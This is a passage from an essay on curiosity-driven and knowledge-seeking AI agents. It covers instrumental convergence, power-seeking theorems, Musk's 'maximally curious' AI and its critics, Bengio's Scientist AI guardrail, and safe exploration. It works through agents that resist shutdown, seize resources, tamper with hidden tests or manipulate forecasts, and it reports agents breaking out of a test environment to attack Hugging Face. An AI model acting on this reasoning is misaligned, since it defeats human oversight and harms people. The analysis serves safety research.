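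The comparison also gave the new method an advantage, because its reward measured performance on the same kind of hidden test as the final score, while the other rewards lacked that information. Mittal and Gupta themselves call its lead in accuracy narrow. The experiment provides stronger evidence against using prediction error to choose what to study than for using hidden-test progress.

### Who writes the test

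The proof assumes that the agent can't inspect, alter or choose the test items. The agents in the main experiment could only choose which puzzles to train on, so the experiment did not test whether an agent with more freedom would violate this assumption. The reward gives such an agent a reason to do so. If it could replace the hidden items with a million 1s, it would soon predict them perfectly and collect nearly the whole possible reward. If it could keep swapping in new items that were easy to learn, it would again be scoring itself on data it had chosen, and its total reward would have no limit. An ideal agent rewarded for information gain has no comparable reason to plant data it can already predict.

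Using data that doesn't exist yet can make a test harder for an agent to reach. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes this for a contest in compressing a fixed sample of English Wikipedia. The contest currently prevents memorization by counting the program's size as well as its errors, but this also excludes large modern models. The paper suggests scoring predictions of future text instead. An agent can't memorize text that nobody has written, but it could make future text easier to predict by publishing enough of its own.

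Someone outside the agent also has to fix the question that the test asks, and the reward is safe from inflation only relative to that question. An agent tested on grid puzzles gets no reward for discovering a new bacterium unless the discovery improves its predictions about grids. Looks's weights also settle in advance which knowledge counts. Mittal and Gupta describe their result as a condition on measurement, not a safety guarantee, and warn that the test may leave out things its users care about.

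Designers could add new items to the hidden test as the agent makes unexpected discoveries, but each addition would give the agent something new to earn, and the rewards would cancel exactly only between additions. If the agent could influence which items they added, for example by reporting only discoveries it was about to master, it would regain some of the control the hidden test was meant to remove.

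## Intellectual goals and the acquisition of resources

An agent that can't cheat to raise its score has to learn or calculate, which takes time, energy and equipment. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, a very capable agent would therefore gather resources and resist shutdown, even if its final goal were as harmless as proving a theorem. The argument is more convincing for some intellectual goals than for others, and it also depends on the agent's abilities and other goals.

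### From chess to the digits of pi

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still cause harm. He uses "drives" to mean tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, he explains that the robot would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could then play no more games. It would also seek more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and its own goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people to get them.

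Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that a chess-playing robot would want money for chess books and tutors. He also expects agents to seek information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. He doesn't treat harm as inevitable, and proposes giving such systems cooperative goals and subjecting them to laws and enforcement.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines a superintelligent agent with a purely intellectual goal, which is to calculate the decimals of pi, and no other values. He defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent agent would care about people. He also defends the instrumental convergence thesis, that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents would pursue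 them. These means include survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources, and the pi-calculating agent has a reason to want all of them.

An older example comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A machine that had to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers to speed up its search for a proof. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites this example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which reports it as something Minsky once suggested. The example illustrates the worry but doesn't show when such a machine would choose to do this.

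### Three kinds of intellectual goal

Proving a theorem, calculating pi and understanding the universe are all intellectual goals, but they differ in whether the agent can ever finish.

An agent may still have a use for more resources after it answers a question that has a definite answer. If it wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, it could keep checking the proof it found. Bostrom discusses a similar case, an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check adds less confidence than the one before, but an agent that maximizes the probability of success will keep checking as long as this has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

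Suppose the agent has finished its proof and thinks there is a 1% chance that it contains an error. Each independent check finds 90% of the remaining errors, and the agent can fix any error it finds. The first check raises its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, the second to 99.99% and the third to 99.999%. A program that verifies proofs would reduce the doubt further, but its hardware might be faulty, or someone might have entered the hypothesis incorrectly. The agent can therefore always gain a little from more computers and more time. But even a small penalty for each check would make it stop. If the penalty equaled a loss of 0.05 percentage points in its chance of success, the agent would stop after two checks.

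An agent may also pursue such a goal forever. If the hypothesis is true but has no proof, the agent will search through possible proofs and may never learn that none exists.

An agent whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi can always use more computers, because the digits never run out and each new one counts as much as the last. This goal involves little curiosity in the sense used elsewhere in this field. A short program generates all the digits, so an ideal agent rewarded for information gain would get no reward for calculating them. The pi-calculating agent might even discard knowledge to save memory. Bostrom compares agents that no longer need knowledge to the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain.

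An agent that wants to understand the universe needs telescopes, laboratories and access to distant places as well as computers. Unlike an agent that only calculates digits of pi, it may have a reason to leave things intact until it has studied them. The entropy of its prior limits how much information it can expect to gain, but this limit may be infinite or too large to matter in practice.

### When building instruments pays

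An agent with a finite goal may still seek more equipment than it has. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent can learn 1,000 bits at a rate of 1 bit per step, and that at each step there is a 0.1% chance that someone shuts it down permanently. It learns the *n*th bit only if it survives *n* steps, which has probability 0.999ⁿ. Adding these probabilities gives an expected total of about 632 bits.

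The agent could instead spend the first 100 steps building instruments that let it learn 10 bits per step. It learns nothing during those steps and might not survive them, but it then needs only 100 more steps to finish. Its expected total rises to about 861 bits. If only 10 bits are available, however, building the instruments isn't worth the delay:

| Plan | Expected bits learned, 10 available | Expected bits learned, 1,000 available |
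| --- | --- | --- |
| Start learning at once | 9.9 | 632 |
| Build instruments first | 9.0 | 861 |
| Start at once, with no risk of shutdown | 10 | 1,000 |

Building the instruments first is the better plan once there are more than about 227 bits to learn. The choice also depends on how long the agent can expect to run and how long building takes. If the agent knows that it must stop after 111 steps, it should start learning at once, but if it has 112 steps, it should build first. With 1,000 bits to learn, it should still build the instruments if this takes 400 steps, but not if it takes 420.

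Removing the shutdown risk is worth 368 bits to the agent that learns slowly, but only 139 bits to one that has built instruments, because the faster agent needs less time. Better equipment can therefore weaken the motive to resist shutdown. A modest goal also makes the motive much weaker, but doesn't eliminate it. With only 10 bits to learn, removing the risk is worth about 0.05 bits, yet the agent would still spend up to five steps disabling the switch if nothing counted against doing so. With 1,000 bits to learn slowly, it would spend up to 459 steps.

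These figures assume that only the agent's own learning counts. If the agent doesn't mind who learns the bits, and its owners will continue from its notes at the same rate, it loses nothing by being shut down. Bostrom makes a related point about software agents, which can copy themselves and may care less about any one copy's survival than about whether a later agent has the same goal. An agent that wants the Riemann hypothesis proved could accept shutdown if someone else would finish the proof. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seekers don't have this reason to accept shutdown, because their goal is their own knowledge.

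### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize the argument. They divide the universe into regions and let the agent act in each one, using a pool of resources that its actions can increase or deplete. The agent's utility is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every outcome there the same score.

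They then consider what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that may borrow resources from elsewhere but pays them back. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose such actions are available in a region to which the agent is indifferent. The model yields three results:

- If the actions don't interfere with the agent's best plan, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
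- If the new resources allow a better outcome than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal plan takes some.
- The same holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as it cares less than it gains from the resources.

Only the first result applies to an agent that can settle its question on the computer it already has. The agent has no reason to take more resources, but no reason not to. The second result also applies as soon as another check would make success slightly more likely. For the pi-calculating agent, it applies whenever more energy would let the agent calculate more digits.

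The third result is that a competing concern stops the agent from acquiring resources only if the agent values it at least as much as the information it expects to gain from them. In the earlier example, the instruments add 229 bits to what the agent expects to learn. If it has to demolish someone's house to build them, it will do so unless it values the house at 229 bits or more. No fixed value protects the house from an agent that calculates pi, because the number of extra digits it could calculate with more equipment keeps growing with the time available.

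Benson-Tilsen and Soares also work out a small example in which each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, the agent destroys all or all but one of the bits in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it turns bits into ones and uses the others for energy. Both regions end up very different from how the agent found them, so an agent that values a region may still be bad for those who live there if it values the wrong things about it.

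The physicist Frank Tipler objects that the universe contains so many resources that a powerful agent would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent could take resources both in space and on Earth, and that it would leave the Earth alone only if it lost more than it gained by taking the resources here. They consider this implausible, since each square meter of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in its plants and other living matter. Others argue that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. The reply is that trade is better for the agent only while it brings more than force would, which depends on how powerful the agent is.

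Both replies are reasonable for an agent that can take what it wants at little risk. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent finds its best plan, and they acknowledge that their model may reveal little about which plans a system with limited computing power would find. They also treat the agent as separate from the regions, so the model can represent the agent's survival only crudely.

### What the power-seeking theorems show

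Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how often power is useful across all the goals an agent might have. Their environments have a finite number of states, the agent always knows which state it is in, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. They define the power of a state *s* as

power(*s*) = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *γ* is the discount factor, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. E is the average over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

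If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. Empowerment also rises with the number of options, but power counts an option only to the extent that some goal makes it valuable.

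The main theorem relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and can either enter the shutdown state or settle in one of three other states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other states makes staying on the best choice. If the four rewards are different, shutdown has the highest one in a quarter of the possible arrangements, and another state has it in the rest. In the game *Pac-Man*, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final state, while a living player can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate capture, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

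Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. The theorems concern optimal behavior, but real systems are rarely optimal. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They prove their results about options and shutdown, but only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends one version of the theory to policies within a fixed margin of the optimum. This covers some imperfect agents, but a trained network may be far from the optimum.

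The theorems are of limited use for an agent that seeks knowledge. Information gain depends on what the agent already knows, so the same state can be rewarding on the first visit and worthless on the second. We could treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state, but the result about shutdown compares plans by their average reward per step. If there are only 1,000 bits to learn, that average approaches zero over a long enough time whether or not the agent is shut down, so every plan is equally good by this standard. But the agent in the earlier example cares about the total it learns, and the risk of shutdown reduces that total by an expected 368 bits.

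An agent that calculates one digit of pi per step receives an average reward of 1 while it runs and 0 after shutdown, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. We don't need a theorem about most goals to see this, because when we know an agent's goal, we can calculate what it favors in a given environment. Such theorems are most useful when we know nothing about the goal.

Turner and colleagues mention Burda and colleagues' curious game-playing agents as an example of instrumental convergence, since avoiding death helps an agent both to finish a game and to satisfy its curiosity. But avoiding death helps satisfy curiosity only when death leads somewhere familiar, as it did in those games.

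### The premises and their critics

The argument that an agent with an intellectual goal will acquire resources needs at least four premises. The agent must be able to plan in the real world, look far enough ahead, have few competing aims, and be able to acquire resources easily. An intellectual goal doesn't guarantee any of these.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. A chess program searches through chess moves, so it can't consider stealing a computer. Similarly, an ordinary program that calculates pi doesn't resist being switched off, because it has no representation of the switch. This objection works against the claim that existing chess programs are dangerous. Omohundro's robot is different because it chooses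 actions by predicting how they will affect the world.

Language-model agents can now do some planning of this kind. In July 2026, more than 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test that included tasks with no legitimate solution. Hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote a report on the incident, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access, and that they often did such things because they seemed generally useful, not as part of a specific plan to cheat. The agents were trying to pass a test, so this isn't direct evidence about agents that want knowledge for its own sake, but it shows that a task with a definite end can lead agents to acquire more resources than their operators gave them.

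An agent must plan far ahead to acquire resources before it starts learning. The simulated knowledge-seekers in Aslanides and colleagues' work planned only six steps ahead, so they would never spend 100 steps building an instrument. Heavy discounting has a similar effect. If the agent in the example multiplied rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay and faced no risk of shutdown, learning at once would be worth about 9 bits, while building first would be worth only about 0.002 bits.

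Discounting doesn't rule out investments that bring quick returns, however. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts exponentially while its resources grow much more slowly, since nothing it sends out can travel faster than light. Resources it would acquire in the distant future are worth almost nothing to it today. But it would also spend the resources needed to acquire them in the distant future, so their value today shrinks by the same factor. If launching a probe is worthwhile now, launching one in a hundred million years can be worthwhile too.

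*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. People often conflate the two, but the second doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. A mathematician could prove more theorems with stolen computers, but most mathematicians also care about honesty, other people and staying out of prison. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that an agent would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power.

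This is a strong objection to predictions about AI systems in general, but a much weaker one to predictions about an agent that values only digits of pi or bits of information, because such an agent has no other goals to weigh against power. It is uncertain whether anyone will build such an agent. Training a system to predict human writing and then rewarding it for many different tasks is more likely to produce a mixture of aims. But the other aims limit the pursuit of power only if they are strong enough, just as the house in the earlier example had to be worth at least 229 bits.

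Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* challenges the more general claim that power is useful for most goals. He responds to Bostrom's 2014 statement that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are selected at random and uses decision theory to predict its choices. He concludes that we shouldn't think the agent more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival, intelligence, technology or resources. An agent with random desires might like a world where it no longer exists just as much as one where it does.

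One reply is that Gallow's models don't contain actions like those on Bostrom's list, which put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. A model of a single choice can't represent this benefit. The reply seems right about the earlier example, where the instruments are useful only for what they let the agent learn later. But the example shows only that an agent with enough to learn can have a reason to acquire resources. It is about a known goal, so it doesn't refute Gallow's claim about randomly selected desires.

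Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Bostrom's and Gallow's. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but doubts it predicts much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For instance, it is unclear whether a radio telescope or a warehouse full of processors gives more power in general, since an agent that calculates pi would choose the processors and one that wants to understand distant galaxies might choose the telescope. Tarsney thinks the prediction becomes more informative if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Such an agent could have both the telescope and the processors, so the difference between the two goals would matter less.

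Bostrom limits his claim about resources. He says that agents without the technology to gather resources easily, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. The same may be true of an agent whose equally powerful competitors have already taken what is within reach. But if resources are easy enough to acquire, even an agent whose goals concern only its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build defenses, or computers to plan how to use the planet better.

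An agent's past behavior is an unreliable guide to its future behavior. While people control the electricity and the laboratories, an agent that wants to calculate pi may do best by cooperating with them. Bostrom warns that it would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, even though its goal had not changed.

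## Curiosity as a safety proposal, and modelling without a drive

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to make advanced AI safe. In April 2023 he announced plans for a "TruthGPT" that would seek to understand the universe. According to The Decoder (2023), he reasoned that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because humans are an interesting part of the universe, just as people would not exterminate chimpanzees. When he presented his company xAI that July, he said he would train its models to be "maximally curious" and predicted that such an AI would be "pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023). In another Fortune (2023) report, he says that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

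Musk gave a longer version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, which requires an AI to be curious and to exist. Such an AI would therefore want intelligence to spread and last, and want to see where humanity goes. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would support people in order to see what they become. But according to the Chinese excerpts in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that an AI vastly more intelligent than people probably wouldn't care about them, and might leave them alone much as people leave chimpanzees in their habitat.

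### The argument, premise by premise

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers can give an AI the final goal of understanding the universe.
2. An agent with this goal values what it can't yet explain, so it prefers a living planet to bare rock.
3. Human society is one of the richest things within its reach, and it keeps changing. The agent can't find out where society is heading without letting it continue.
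4. Keeping people is cheap. Musk told Patel that eliminating humanity would provide material for only a very small number of extra robots.
5. The agent will therefore preserve people and help them flourish.

The fourth premise is plausible as far as matter goes, since all human bodies together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. But people also use land and energy and might interfere with the agent's plans, so an agent seeking resources would take more than their atoms into account.

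Musk presents curiosity as a way to improve the odds of a good outcome, not as a guarantee. He thinks people can't stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, so they can only try to give it good values. He also worries about whose morality would be programmed into an AI. If he is right about control, showing that curiosity is risky isn't enough to refute him. A critic would also need to propose a safer goal or a way to avoid building such an AI.

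### Interesting to study, but not well treated

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. He argued that a curious AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He noted that scientists have built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

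The mathematics of information gain supports this objection. Suppose an agent wants to know how some hardship affects people and has 1,000 people to study. If individuals vary equally with and without the hardship, the agent gets its most precise estimate by exposing 500 and sparing 500. If it knew almost nothing about the answer beforehand and exposes only 100, the variance of its estimate is 2.8 times as large and it learns about 0.74 bits less. The agent therefore earns more reward by harming 400 more people, for less than one extra bit. The reward doesn't favor cruelty as such, and the agent would be just as willing to study a kindness whose effects it didn't know.

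Musk's comparison with chimpanzees has the same gap. He told Patel that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have created protected zones for them. People have also kept chimpanzees in medical laboratories to learn from them, which is much the same reason Musk thinks an AI would keep us. The protected zones depend largely on people caring about chimpanzees or about nature, and a goal of understanding doesn't provide that care. Patel objected that people try to understand the universe without trying to expand the chimpanzee population. Musk answered that he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness, but this adds a second goal instead of deriving it from the first.

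Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a horrible outcome even if an AI finds something like humans the most fascinating thing possible. An AI that valued people as historical relics might preserve their brains or keep a digital record of how their atoms were arranged.

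### Other uses for the same matter

The other main objection is that an AI could learn more from something other than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, for almost any set of values, an AI could build and study minds more fascinating than ours. Patel asked Musk why the AI wouldn't be more interested in what it could turn people into. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity, and that a few more identical robots would teach the AI little, while eliminating humanity would lose all the information associated with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that an AI that values variety could make its robots different.

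The formal rewards show when each side is right. The expected information gain from a fixed object can't exceed the agent's initial uncertainty about it, so curiosity would protect an unchanging population only until the agent had learned enough about it. A changing society can keep supplying information forever, like the loaded coin that someone keeps swapping for a newly loaded one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that what there is to learn about people today yields 10 bits per year at first, and this yield halves every century. Social change adds a constant number of new bits per year. The agent could permanently put the same land and energy to another use that yields 6 bits per year. If it plans for an unlimited future and doesn't discount, it should switch once people yield less than that:

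| New bits per year from social change | Years until the agent replaces people |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 74 |
| 3 | 174 |
| 5 | 332 |
| 6 or more | never |

Social change protects people permanently only if it supplies at least as much information as the best alternative. An agent can think of better alternatives as it becomes more capable, so people may become less safe even if they stay just as interesting. If the best alternative were worth 20 bits per year, the agent in the bottom row would replace people at once unless social change supplied more than 10 bits per year.

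The agent does have some reason to wait, because it can't undo the replacement. If it might later discover that people had more to teach, it should put off destroying them as long as it loses little by waiting. But this reason weakens as the agent becomes more certain that it understands them.

The answer also depends on what the agent's hypotheses are about. If they concern the general rules of human behavior, the agent eventually learns these rules, and the remaining unpredictability of individual lives teaches it nothing more, like further tosses of a coin whose bias it already knows. If they also cover every event in history, society always supplies new information, but so does a screen of static, which supplies far more bits for the same energy. Alexander's worry that an AI might replace humans with random noise applies to this second kind of agent. To protect people through curiosity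 alone, a designer would have to find hypotheses that make human history worth learning and static not worth learning. This would mean choosing what matters, much as programming in morality does.

Alexander predicts that a curious superintelligence would scan all humans, destroy the originals and run simplified simulations. Musk could partly reply that a simulation follows the rules its builder put in, so it can't reveal that those rules are wrong about real people, and an AI that was unsure of them would need real people to test them on. But it might need only a few, and it could keep them in a laboratory.

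Mowshowitz raises a different problem, which is that an agent whose goal is to understand the universe can make the universe easier to understand. It could most easily answer the question of where humanity will go by ensuring that humanity goes nowhere. Alexander imagines an AI that empties the solar system so that it can be sure of every fact about it. These objections apply to an agent that scores itself by how little remains unknown to it, but an agent that scores itself by how much it learns would lose future reward by simplifying the world. "Understanding the universe" could mean either goal, so where the two conflict, the phrase leaves open whether the agent has a reason to destroy things or to keep them.

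### Getting the goal into the machine

All of this assumes that someone could make an AI curious in the intended sense. Alexander doubts it, because training rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. An AI might pass every test of curiosity by exploring the jungles of Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune, yet be curious only about things that already exist. It might then forbid people to have children, because new people would only make the world more complicated. The example is fanciful, but Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the same problem on a small scale when their agent ran past the coin.

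In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite xAI's own experience with Grok. When Grok had instructions not to shy away from well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please and that the problem went deeper than its instructions. The incident is weak evidence about the final goals of a future superintelligence, since it involved a chatbot responding to a prompt, but it does show that xAI asked for truthfulness, got something very different, and couldn't easily fix it.

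Even an AI that reliably seeks the truth about physics might still have bad aims. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. Musk replied that they were stuck in those systems and didn't necessarily believe in them. But Patel's point was only that people can do accurate physics while serving a terrible cause, and Musk conceded this in his reply. Musk also argued that reality is the best test of an AI's work, because a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel answered that an AI could respect the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it had built.

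Alexander prefers an AI that follows orders. If Musk ordered such an AI to be maximally curious and it began vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop, whereas an AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to listen. Musk would probably answer that nobody can give orders to a superintelligence, and this is their main disagreement. If people can keep a very capable AI obedient, they gain little by building in an irrevocable goal. Otherwise, they get only one chance to choose the goal, which makes the objections to curiosity more serious.

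### Useful inquiry without curiosity

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could learn without developing curiosity, so designers can't assume that it will arise on its own. They call it a false dilemma to suppose that an AI must either delight in discovery or take no interest in anything new. An agent can instead estimate the value of information, meaning how much a fact is likely to help with its other goals. In the earlier bet on the loaded coin, the agent cared only about the dollar, yet it paid for the first practice toss and ignored the second.

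A natural objection is that nobody can calculate the value of an unexpected discovery. A curious person might dig up an odd-looking patch of soil and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human instincts about what to investigate come from past cases in which investigating proved useful, and that an AI could learn the same lesson as a policy. It might investigate every strange squawk in the bathroom but only those patches of soil that are easy to dig up. It could also revise this policy faster than evolution can revise an instinct. They compare wanting to feel curiosity with wanting a drug that makes it delightful to open car doors. People open car doors to get into the car, but someone who enjoyed opening them for its own sake might never drive anywhere.

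They also describe an AI that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It might spend a million years and an entire galaxy trying every plausible recipe without repeating one. Once further improvements became negligible, it would use the rest of its resources to make the best recipe. It would look extremely curious for as long as it had something useful to learn, so watching an agent explore, even for a long time, may not reveal whether it values knowledge for its own sake.

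The argument is convincing against the claim that intelligence must bring curiosity with it, but it doesn't show that an advanced AI will lack curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that language models might pick up useful strategies as final goals, as humans did. They also suggest that a curious AI might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation, which is harder to reconcile with the rest of their case. They argue that an AI that wants titanium cubes would refuse to start wanting happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to stop valuing it. It would give up its curiosity only if that curiosity were a habit that served other goals, or if those goals mattered more to it.

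### Scientist AI

If useful inquiry doesn't require curiosity, designers could try to build a system with neither curiosity nor any other goal in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes such a system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without acting on the world. This is nearly the opposite of the knowledge-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau recommended, although both designs focus on knowledge.

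The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights them by their probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(theory | data) × *P*(answer | question, theory)

After the loaded coin lands heads once, the two theories have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Asked for the probability that the next toss will land heads, the system answers 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The system's score does not depend on whether anyone then tosses the coin.

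Training still rewards accurate predictions, but on data the system didn't choose. The prediction-seeking agent with a delusion box could make its observations easier to predict, whereas a system scored on a fixed set of past data can't change what it has to predict. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to treat a sentence in its data as something a person wrote, which may or may not be true. A model that merely imitates people could pick up their goals, including the desire to survive, along with their knowledge.

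The system can again have a reason to tamper if its answers affect the data that will later score it. Suppose people ask whether a bank will fail. If the system publishes a probability of 99%, depositors panic and the bank fails 99% of the time; if it publishes 1%, the bank fails 1% of the time. Both answers are accurate, and their average surprisal is only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a 50% forecast that left the chance of failure at 50%. Training on such outcomes would favor answers that control events. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and never to score it on events its answers have influenced.

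In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Bengio said at the launch that the guardrail would have to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so safety would depend on non-agentic systems keeping pace with agents.

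### Who chooses the experiments?

A scientist who only explains old data will eventually get stuck, so a useful Scientist AI also has to help decide what to observe next. It can do this by estimating how much information each candidate experiment is expected to provide about the competing theories. It would rate the first toss of the loaded coin at 0.531 bits and a toss of the fair coin at 0. People can then weigh these estimates against cost and danger and decide which experiments to run.

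A knowledge-seeking agent would receive this same number as its reward, so using it to rate experiments may bring the goal back. If people always run the top-rated experiment, they and the system together behave like an information-gain agent, even though neither is one alone. This combined agent would be shortsighted if the system rated only single experiments. In the earlier example, an agent spent 100 steps building instruments before it learned anything. Each of those steps yields 0 bits by itself, so none would ever be the top-rated experiment. If people instead ask for the best research program over the next 200 steps, the top-rated program will include building instruments and any other preparation that helps, including getting resources or preventing a shutdown. Long-range planning thus brings back the incentives that Omohundro and Bostrom described, whoever carries out the plan.

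The choice of training reward also matters. A system rewarded for accurate estimates gains nothing when people approve the experiment it ranks highest. If designers instead reward it for the information its approved proposals produce, they also reward persuasive proposals, and the system may learn to play down the risks.

A system that searches through many designs tends to select experiments whose value it overestimates. Suppose 1,000 experiments are each worth 1 bit, but the system's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The top-rated experiment will appear to be worth about 2.6 bits. Similarly, if people pick the design that looks safest, they may select one whose harm the system underestimates. Independent checks and a narrower search would reduce this effect, but they would also slow the work down.

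A common objection to any AI without goals is that someone will give it goals. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* makes this point in a criticism of OpenAI that also applies here: "It is not an agent? We can and will make it an agent." With a Scientist AI, this would take little more than a program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve some goal and then carries out that action. People would also be strongly tempted to do this. The agent built by Storck and colleagues, which chose its own actions by how much it learned from them, eventually learned far faster than it would have by exploring at random. People choose experiments much better than chance, but a laboratory that waits for human approval could still fall behind one that doesn't.

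Bengio and colleagues can reply that the guardrail is meant for a world where others build agents. That addresses some of the danger, but their design can't force anyone to use a guardrail or leave the loop open, so it also needs rules and enforcement.

They also hope that a Scientist AI could help researchers work out how to build safe agents. Yudkowsky and Soares are skeptical of such plans in general, because they think an AI able to solve the problem would be smart enough to be dangerous, and people couldn't tell a correct solution from a flawed one. A system with no goals would at least have no motive to deceive the researchers. Its honest probabilities would also be more useful than a confident recommendation. But people can check how well calibrated those probabilities are only on questions whose answers they eventually learn, and they may not learn whether a design for a superintelligent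 agent is safe until someone builds it.

It is also uncertain whether a trained network would lack goals. Just as a reward during training doesn't necessarily become the network's goal, a network that was never rewarded for acquiring knowledge could still develop a tendency to seek it if that helped it predict. The 2025 paper argues that its training objective gives no incentive for this, but it is a research plan and doesn't test a system capable enough to settle the question.

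## Exploration under safety constraints

A Scientist AI can rate experiments, but someone still has to run them, and some facts about danger can be learned only by taking the risk. Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping the chance or amount of harm below a set limit. Every known method requires some knowledge of the danger in advance and leaves some facts unlearned.

### A door that may explode

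An agent rewarded for gaining information reaches a closed door and estimates a 5% chance that opening it will set off an explosion. Opening the door would resolve this uncertainty, so the expected information gain is the entropy of a 5% chance, 0.286 bits, if the agent registers the outcome.

If the explosion would destroy the agent, its choice is like the one the knowledge-seeking agent KL-KSA faces at a door that may hide a trap. With *R* bits left to learn elsewhere, the expected loss is 0.05*R*, so opening the door is worthwhile only if *R* is below 0.286/0.05, or about 5.7 bits. The threshold is lower if the agent would be destroyed before it could register the explosion, because it would then learn only by surviving, which happens in 95% of cases and yields 0.074 bits.

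| What the explosion destroys | Expected gain (bits) | Expected loss (bits) | The agent opens the door if |
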